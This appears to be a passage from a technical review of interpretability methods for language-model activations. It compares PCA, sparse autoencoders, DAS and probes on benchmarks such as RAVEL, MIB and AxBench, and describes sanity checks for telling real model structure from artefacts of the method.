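When there are far more texts than dimensions, a CCA score of 1 means that for any linear probe on the narrower matrix, there is an equally accurate one on the wider matrix. A low average score is harder to interpret, because the unmatched directions may be unimportant noise. A high CKA score is evidence only that the directions with the most variance arrange the texts similarly. A low CKA score does not show that the matrices contain different information, because a rescaled direction, a few outliers or noise could also cause it.

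Rankings of similarity scores are usually more reliable than single scores. If layer 10 of one model is closer to layer 12 of another model than to layer 30 of that model, sample-size bias is a less likely explanation because it affects all the comparisons similarly. An outlier dimension present in only some layers could still produce such a ranking, so the comparison is worth repeating without outliers and with a second measure. None of these measures tests whether two models compute their outputs in the same way. Testing that requires interventions.

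The scores also indicate which factorisations would give matching results on both matrices. If CKA is exactly 1, the matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection and a scale factor, so PCA gives the same coefficients up to sign and scale, and k-means has the same best clusters. NMF results may still differ, because a rotation can introduce negative entries. If CCA is 1 and both matrices have the same number of dimensions, ICA can recover the same sources from each, since it whitens the data first, but the PCA and k-means results for the two matrices may be completely different. SAE components may not match even with a perfect score, because they can differ between random seeds on identical activations.

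## Do different methods give the same answer on the same activations?

Two methods can agree about a model in several ways. Their components may point in nearly the same directions. The directions may differ, but people may give them the same name because they see the same concept in the texts that score highly on them. Or the components may have the same effect when researchers use them to change activations. None of these guarantees the others. In the earlier two-class example, the difference in means and the LDA direction separate the same labels, but their cosine similarity is only 0.75.

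Most studies that run several methods on the same activations compare the effects of interventions, because these give every method a score on the same scale. They rarely report how similar the methods' directions are. Directions for the same concept can be only loosely similar, as with the ICA and SAE components for the word "after".

### Changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether methods can find the part of an activation that holds a single fact. For example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the researchers replace part of its activation for "Paris" with the same part of its activation for "Tokyo". If that part holds the continent, the model should answer "Asia". If it holds nothing else, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same replacement. The score is the average of two success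 rates:

score = ½ (share of target facts that change as intended + share of other facts that stay the same)

The dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four facts about each. The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on entities and on sentence templates left out of the training data, and reported each method's best layer.

| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New templates |
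|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | Activations | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | Activations | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Masked neurons | Effects of interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Effects of interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to preserve other facts | Effects of interventions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

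The ranking is less clear than it looks. An intervention with no effect would score about 50%, because it would preserve every other fact and change none of the target facts. PCA and the SAE scored lower than that, so their scores are mainly evidence that swapping the chosen components did damage. They also had a weaker way of choosing components. A linear classifier picked the ones that best predicted the fact, but the model may not use those components.

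SAEs have a further disadvantage in this test, because a swap rebuilds the activation from the SAE's components and loses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. PCA and DAS only rotate the activation, so they lose nothing.

The same pairs of facts were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, despite the methods' different training objectives. Huang and colleagues found that changing a city's country also tended to change its language, and that latitude and longitude were similarly entangled. Correlations between the facts themselves are less likely to be the whole explanation, because latitude and longitude are much less closely related in the world than country and language. For other pairs, the entanglement depended on the training objective. When the researchers trained DAS only to change the continent, swapping its subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training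 it to preserve the other facts as well greatly reduced this side effect.

### The ranking changes with the variable

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which also includes multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. It uses a better method to choose PCA and SAE components, a mask trained on the effects of interventions. The mask has one number per component, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. The intervention then replaces the values of components marked 1 with those from the other prompt, as DAS does with its rotated coordinates. Mueller and colleagues also apply the mask directly to the dimensions of the hidden state. They call this baseline desiderata-based masking (DBM), and the table below lists it as "masked neurons".

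One of the variables is a pointer to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The hypothesis is that the model first works out that option's position and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in one prompt and second in another, and the prompts use different letters. Transferring the pointer from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer with the letter of the first prompt's second option. Transferring the answer itself would instead make the model give the correct letter from the second prompt.

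Shafran and colleagues added their mixture of factor analysers (MFA) to the benchmark and took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best layer.

| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | Masked neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
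| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

On Gemma, PCA trails the SAE slightly for all three facts about cities but leads by 13 points for the pointer. PCA also leads on school science questions, where Mueller and colleagues report pointer scores of 81% for PCA and 70% for the SAE on Gemma, and 83% and 67% on Llama. PCA may do better here because the multiple-choice prompts share a format and differ in the position of the answer, so the pointer accounts for much of the variance, which PCA is designed to capture. The SAEs came from public collections and were trained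 on general text, where such prompts are presumably rare.

DAS usually scores highest, but not always. One test was to find a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. On Gemma, DAS reached only 35%, compared with 43% for masked neurons and 44% for both PCA and the SAE. On Llama, DAS again scored highest, with 65%. The low scores for every method on Gemma could mean that the model does not use a carry variable of this kind, or that all the methods failed to find it.

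In the last layers of Llama, the SAE's city scores level off at about 62% for continents, 56% for languages and 50% for countries. These are probably the scores of a swap that does nothing, because the "new" answer is already correct when the two cities share the attribute, and they are more likely to share a continent than a country. Measured from these levels, PCA and the SAE learned almost nothing about languages, and the MFA's lead is larger than it looks from the raw percentages.

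The MFA comparison has its own problems. Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixtures to the benchmark's training texts, with only 25 to 250 regions, and reported the best of several settings. The SAEs were not adapted to the benchmark in this way. The MFA also scores 82% for continents in Llama's last layer, where changing the activation at the city's token can hardly affect the answer. This score may therefore come from changing the activation at the last token of the prompt, which already largely determines the output.

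### Agreement about where, disagreement about what

The methods gave closely matching results for where the pointer appears. On Gemma, PCA, the SAE, the MFA and masked neurons all dipped at layer 16 and had their highest score at layer 17. PCA, for example, rose from 36.6% at layer 16 to 77.9% at layer 17. On Llama, all four scores also rose sharply between these layers, by 31 to 37 points. The methods share the same prompts and a similar mask, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, but such a sharp change at the same layer is hard to attribute to any one decomposition.

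Choosing the best layer exaggerates the differences between methods. Averaged over all 26 layers of Gemma, the pointer scores are 54% for PCA and 51% for both the SAE and the MFA. At layer 17, they range from 65% to 80%. An analyst who has to pick a layer without the benchmark's answers might see little difference between the three methods.

To find out which part of the MFA mattered, Shafran and colleagues let the mask select only centroids, not the local directions. On Gemma, the scores for continents, languages and countries stayed at 86%, 64% and 59%, but the pointer score fell from 80% to 39%. This suggests that the model stores facts about cities as regions and the pointer as variation within regions.

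A second control, which replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser, complicates this interpretation. The single analyser has local directions but only one region. It matched the full mixture on the facts about cities but reached only about 35% for the pointer on both models. For the cities, using only regions therefore worked as well as using only directions, so success under intervention cannot show which description fits the model's own geometry. Both were necessary for the pointer, which is better evidence for local structure, at least among models with this few directions.

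*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods trained with non-linear functions located variables substantially better. This suggests that rotations miss part of the structure, but because non-linear functions are more flexible, they can also more easily construct a variable that the model does not represent separately.

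### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The supervised methods learned each concept from 72 short texts that expressed it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that did not, written by the Gemma models. The detection test also included misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

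The researchers measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0.

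| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a small number of added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE component chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE component chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
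| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The difference in means and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means was more than twice as good for steering. Marks and Tegmark found a similar gap for truth in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, so the gap is not limited to one concept or model family.

Detection and steering also differed for the SAEs. Choosing the component using the training texts instead of its published label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The labels therefore caused much of the SAEs' poor detection score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written labels often describe particular words and miss broader concepts. The SAEs for the smaller model were also trained on the base version of Gemma but tested on the chat version.

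A classifier that only counted words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914 on this benchmark, so a high detection score is weak evidence of a good representation. The texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept evidently shared a lot of vocabulary. Wu and colleagues also tested a more realistic mix, in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The order of the methods changed little. SAEs still did poorly, and PCA got worse.

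The comparison put PCA at a disadvantage by using the first component of the texts that contained the concept. This is the direction in which those texts differ most from each other, rather than the one that distinguishes them from other texts. Including texts without the concept made no significant difference, presumably because other topics and styles still accounted for most of the variance.

The results also varied a lot around these averages. The difference in means beat the SAE on only 59% of the concepts, counting ties as half. Its lead was much smaller in the later layers. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.322 to the SAE's 0.191 at layer 20, but 0.158 to 0.140 at layer 31.

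Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They selected and labelled the components with a supervised procedure and report that SAEs then came close to LoRA. This large improvement on the original results supports the view that choosing the component was a major part of the problem. But supervision removes the original advantage of SAEs, which was to provide useful directions without labels. Prompting also scored well above LoRA in AxBench, so an SAE that matched LoRA would still score below prompting.

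Jørgensen and Hansen also found that components selected using only their interpretability-based steps had surprisingly strong effects that matched the components' labels. Readable labels can therefore match causal effects more often than AxBench suggested. Contrary to an earlier study, they report that very sparse coefficients may not be necessary for this.

### What survived when researchers changed the clustering

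Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) examined a single question with several analyses in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They asked seven chat models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters to identify the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt and scaled it to length one. They then compared k-means clusters of these states with the 28 labels, with seven broader families such as joy and fear, and with four kinds of sentiment.

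The silhouette score was highest with two clusters in all seven models, but this doesn't prove that there are two separate groups, as in the earlier example of points spread evenly along a line. The content of the clusters is more informative, since one contained mostly positive comments and the other mostly negative ones. Using the clusters to classify positive and negative comments gave an average accuracy of 78% to 84% over the two classes. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit the division neatly.

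With 28 clusters, the match with the 28 labels was weak, peaking between 0.17 and 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Two comments with different labels ended up in the same cluster more often when their labels belonged to the same family (5% to 6% of the time) than when they belonged to different families (about 3%).

Iyer and colleagues repeated this analysis with 7, 14, 20, 28 and 35 clusters, three random seeds and several layers. The family effect was positive and statistically significant every time. The ranking of individual pairs, such as fear and nervousness, was also fairly stable; median correlations with the main analysis ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

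The effect was much less reliable with agglomerative clustering. Depending on the model, it was positive in 35% to 93% of configurations and significant in 10% to 80%. The median correlations between the pair rankings fell to between 0.03 and 0.69. Varying only the seed and the number of clusters would have made the rankings look robust.

The researchers caution that they changed the distance measure along with the algorithm, from Euclidean to cosine. This probably explains little of the difference. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs of comments by distance in the same order. The agglomerative analysis also used a smaller, more balanced sample, with at most 100 comments per label, whereas the full dataset had 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 expressing grief. The algorithm and the sample are therefore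 the more likely causes, and running k-means on the smaller sample would help to distinguish between them.

The family effect also held in a test that did not use clustering. The average hidden states of emotions from the same family were more similar than those of emotions from different families, and the difference was significant in all seven models. Only the k-means results support the claims about particular pairs of emotions, and several of those pairs involve rare labels such as nervousness, which had only 85 comments.

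Linear probes predicted the 28 labels with F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40, averaged equally over the labels. These scores are far from perfect, but they show that the hidden states contain much more detail than a division into positive and negative. The average hidden states of the 28 labels also varied along roughly 8 to 12 dimensions. This doesn't contradict the clustering results, because a probe can detect a distinction along some direction even when no gap separates the groups.

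The results also depended on how the researchers collected the activations. In the smallest Llama model, averaging over the words of the comment instead of using the final position reduced the best match with the 28 labels from 0.171 to 0.045. Using the comment alone, without a question about emotion, reduced it to 0.106. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about emotions even if they used the same clustering algorithm.

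### Which claims have been stable?

Different methods have agreed more on broad findings than on details. They have agreed on the layer where a variable becomes available, on which facts are hard to separate and on the tendency of related emotions to lie close together. The exact clusters, the ranking of pairs and the preferred set of components have depended much more on the method.

Methods trained on the intended effect have fairly consistently ranked above the others. DAS is usually the best at locating variables, and ReFT-r1 steers better than the other single directions in AxBench. They do well partly because they train on something close to what the benchmarks measure. The unsupervised methods have no consistent order. PCA beats SAEs on the multiple-choice pointer but loses to them in AxBench, and the SAE results depend heavily on who or what selects the component.

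Agreement on directions has been tested least. Two methods can get the same benchmark score while changing different parts of the activation, as the two reduced versions of the MFA did for facts about cities. A direct test would be to swap one method's component and measure how much the other method's coefficient changes.

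## How can structure in the model be told from structure made by the method?

Every method for decomposing activations returns a result, even when there is no structure to find. K-means divides evenly spread points into clusters, ICA returns a full set of components when no independent sources exist, and PCA turns random walks into smooth curves. A finding is evidence about a language model only if the same analysis gives a different result when the structure is missing. Researchers can make this comparison by changing the model, the method, the sample, the texts, the test conditions, the labels or the activation itself, and each change rules out a different explanation.

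### An untrained model

A result that also appears in an untrained network is no evidence of learning, because random weights contain nothing learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs for randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. A third used the model's weights from before the first training step.

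For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 components. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to predict whether these were the tokens that activated the component. In many settings, the scores for trained and randomised models were similar, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. The researchers also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

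A random network can produce readable components because it still turns each word into a consistent vector. Suppose an activation is x = fD, where only a few coefficients in f are non-zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

xW = f(DW)

The components change from D to DW but the coefficients stay the same, so an SAE can still find them. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one component responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers".

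The trained models differed from the randomised ones in how many different tokens a component responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each component's activation across tokens, which is zero for a component that responds to one token and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had components that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

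*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on layer 10 of Pythia 1B with other measures. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher than those for the untrained one in automated interpretability, but much higher in sparse probing. Probes applied directly to the residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. Evidently, a probe can often identify a text's language or subject from its words even after random processing. A probe's accuracy on the trained model should therefore be compared with 84%, not with the 50% expected from guessing.

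The untrained model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the components for one class harms only that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as better separation, because the untrained model's probes were much less accurate before any components were removed. The score may also be higher because components for single words have few side effects on other classes. The comparison only partly answers Heap and colleagues, since it covers one layer of one model and uses a different interpretability test.

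An untrained model is also a weak baseline for detecting some artefacts. Massive activations develop during training, so a principal component that merely follows them would be absent from the untrained model and would pass this control.

### A partly random method

Training an SAE on a model's activations may add little to what random directions would capture, even if the model has learned a great deal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by freezing parts of SAEs at random values. In one version, the components were frozen and the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder directions were frozen, while the encoder thresholds and the components were trained. In a softer version, the components could also change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

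The table shows averages over three seeds for batch Top-k SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing uses the single best component for each concept. Causal editing is the RAVEL score for changing one fact while preserving others.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Components kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
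| Random components | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also similar, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the softer version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained SAEs and that these measures cannot show whether an SAE has learned meaningful components.

The results of their significance tests are more mixed. For each measure, they compared fully trained SAEs with frozen versions 30 times, covering five frozen versions, two types of SAE and three layers from two models. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three seeds per version, the other comparisons are weak evidence that the versions are equally good. No frozen version in the table comes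 close to the fully trained SAEs on all three measures, and the one with the best probing score has the worst editing score.

Causal editing was a poor test at the other two layers, where even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. This is barely above the score of a swap that changes nothing, so the frozen versions could hardly have scored much lower.

The softer version is also less random than it sounds. A component of length one can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any chosen direction at a right angle to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 with a concept would be very high. The softer version's good scores therefore do not show that random components are enough.

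The researchers also ran SAEs on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known components in 100 dimensions. About 20 components were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the components, but the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones. Recovery may be easier in a real model, because components interfere with each other much less in thousands of dimensions than in 100.

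Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between them on each measure. A simpler equivalent for PCA and ICA is to rotate the components at random within the subspace they span and score the rotated set the same way.

### Another seed or sample

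Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia 160M to measure how much SAE components depend on the random starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for all nine and changed only the seed.

To compare two SAEs, the researchers paired their components to maximise the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

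By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 components shared 42% of them. Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the components in an average SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 components shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than Top-k SAEs, which may partly explain why earlier studies reported much more overlap.

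A component that does not recur in another SAE may still respond to something real. One component responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, yet the component paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Each SAE seems to find only some of many possible patterns, so a missing component is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept.

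Agreement between SAEs can also come from the training procedure. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all SAEs in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between its SAEs for neighbouring layers may partly come from this shared seed.

The components an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For batch Top-k SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the components strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with far less data, so good reconstruction does not show that the components would stay the same with more training. The highest achievable match may be well below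 100%, because SAEs trained on identical data differ between seeds.

Sometimes individual components change between fits but the space they span does not. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable SAE components cluster in small subspaces that do recur. To check for this, an analyst can take a component d of length one from one fit and orthonormal vectors e₁ to eₖ that span the matching subspace from another, and compute

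share = (d·e₁)² + (d·e₂)² + … + (d·eₖ)²

If d lies halfway between e₁ and e₂, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71, but the share is 1 because d lies entirely in the plane they span. The same subspace has recurred with rotated axes, as can happen when PCA components have nearly equal variance.

### Other texts

Testing a pattern on a second sample from the same corpus cannot show whether the pattern is specific to that corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and other directions in BERT. Within one corpus, the top sentences for a direction often shared an obvious concept, but in another corpus the top sentences for the same direction shared a different one. The researchers attributed this to the geometry of BERT's representations and to each corpus covering only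 a narrow part of possible English text.

Suppose a direction's score is the sum of two properties, how formal a sentence is and how many dates it contains. In a collection of novels with hardly any dates, the most formal sentences will score highest. In an encyclopaedia, where nearly every sentence is equally formal, the sentences with the most dates will score highest. "Formality" and "dates" each accurately describe the top sentences in one collection, but only half of what the direction measures.

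Analysts can reduce this risk by pooling several corpora and reading sentences from the whole range of scores, not only the highest. They can also write new sentences, changing one property at a time, as Liu and Han did for ICA components. In the example, adding a date to an informal sentence would raise its score and show that the label "formality" is incomplete.

### Other behaviour

A decomposition can describe activations accurately and still fail to predict the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained Transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets and completing computer code, then used SVD or clustering to simplify the representations inside the attention blocks. They compared the simplified models' predictions with those of the originals.

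The simplified models behaved much like the originals on examples similar to the training data, but less so on new kinds of examples, such as more deeply nested brackets. Sometimes the original model handled the new examples correctly and the simplified one did not, and sometimes the simplified model did better. An analyst who studied only the simplified model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well the original generalises.

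Discarding a direction that hardly matters on the training data can cause large errors on other data. Suppose a direction moves an activation by one unit in one of every 1,000 training examples and does nothing in the rest. Its variance is about 0.001, so SVD would probably discard it. If the simplified model then disagrees with the original only on those rare examples, the two agree on 99.9% of the training data. On a test where half of the examples are of the rare kind, agreement falls to 50%.

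If a model run with only its leading components is accurate on inputs like those used for the fit, this shows only that the components are sufficient for such inputs. Researchers should therefore also test the model on inputs unlike those used for the fit.

### Shuffled labels

Testing a probe on new examples removes most of the risk that it has fitted meaningless labels. Repeating the whole analysis with shuffled labels shows how much of that risk remains, including any advantage gained by trying many layers, components or settings and reporting the best result.

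If an analyst repeats the analysis with m different shuffles and b of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

(b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Shai and colleagues used one form of this control to check their belief-state fractal.

The shuffle has to preserve any grouping in the data. If each document contributes ten sentences that share a label, the analyst should shuffle labels between documents. If labels were shuffled between individual sentences, the probe could no longer gain from recognising the document. The shuffled task would then be harder than the original, and the probe's accuracy on the real labels would look better than it should.

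Probes can also memorise words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang controlled for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on new sentences only by remembering the labels of words it has seen. If it reaches 90% accuracy on real grammatical labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorising words. A larger gap is better evidence that the activations represent grammar.

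### Interventions and dormant pathways

Interventions test whether a component affects the output, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a successful intervention may work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their argument is easiest to see in a small network. Suppose the network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

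y = 2h₂ + h₃

where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third coordinates. The first coordinate contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). An analyst replaces the first activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the second's, which changes the first activation to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The intervention appears to work perfectly even though the direction excludes the third coordinate, the only one that the network normally uses.

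The swap works because it turns the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second. If the analyst removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the direction becomes (0, 1, 0). Both activations are zero along this direction, so swapping them does nothing. Another warning sign is that the second coordinate reaches 2, although it is zero for every real input. Makelov and colleagues report similar cases in two language-model tasks, choosing which name completes a sentence and recalling facts.

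In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that explanations most people would accept as correct can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so the proposed test can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions reported in real language models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

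The reply gives a good reason not to discard a subspace merely because part of it cannot affect the output. But in the small example, a perfect score still identifies the wrong pathway. Analysts can still use the test to decide which results to examine more closely, for instance by checking whether the edited activations resemble any that the model produces by itself.

### Checking the claim that "component 3 encodes formality"

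Suppose an analyst applies PCA to the hidden states of 50,000 sentences from the web. People have rated the formality of 400 of these sentences, 20 from each of 20 websites. Component 3 has the highest correlation with the ratings, 0.6, and its top sentences come from contracts and court rulings. The analyst can test the claim as follows:

1. Run the same sentences through a copy of the model with random weights, repeat the PCA and find the component that correlates best with the ratings, whatever its number. If the correlation is again about 0.6, words such as "hereby" may account for the original result, and it is no evidence that the model has learned about formality.

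2. Rotate the ten leading components at random many times and record the best correlation in each rotated set. If it is often 0.6 or higher, the subspace contains information about formality, but PCA's choice of axes has added nothing. Component 3 then has no special claim to the label.

3. Repeat the PCA on sentences from other websites. If component 3 does not recur but nearly all of it lies in the new leading subspace, the claim should be about the subspace. If it lies mostly outside, the component probably reflects the particular websites in the first sample.

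4. Score sentences from emails, novels and film subtitles. If the highest-scoring ones are merely long, or all concern the law, "formality" was a description of the web sample and the component measures something else.

5. Keep only the leading components, including component 3, and let the model write greetings for different kinds of letter. If its choices match those of the full model for familiar letters but not for new kinds, the components leave out something that the model uses to choose between formal and informal language.

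6. Exchange the sets of ratings between websites at random and search all the components again. If the best correlation often reaches 0.6, the original one could be a product of the search. This can easily happen with only 20 websites, because sentences from the same site tend to have similar scores.

7. Raise and lower component 3 while the model writes, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. If the text becomes no more or less formal, the model may not use this component for formality, or other directions may make up for the change. If random directions work equally well, the size of the change explains the effect. If the effect disappears when the analyst removes the part of the direction that later blocks cannot read, the intervention may have worked through a dormant pathway.
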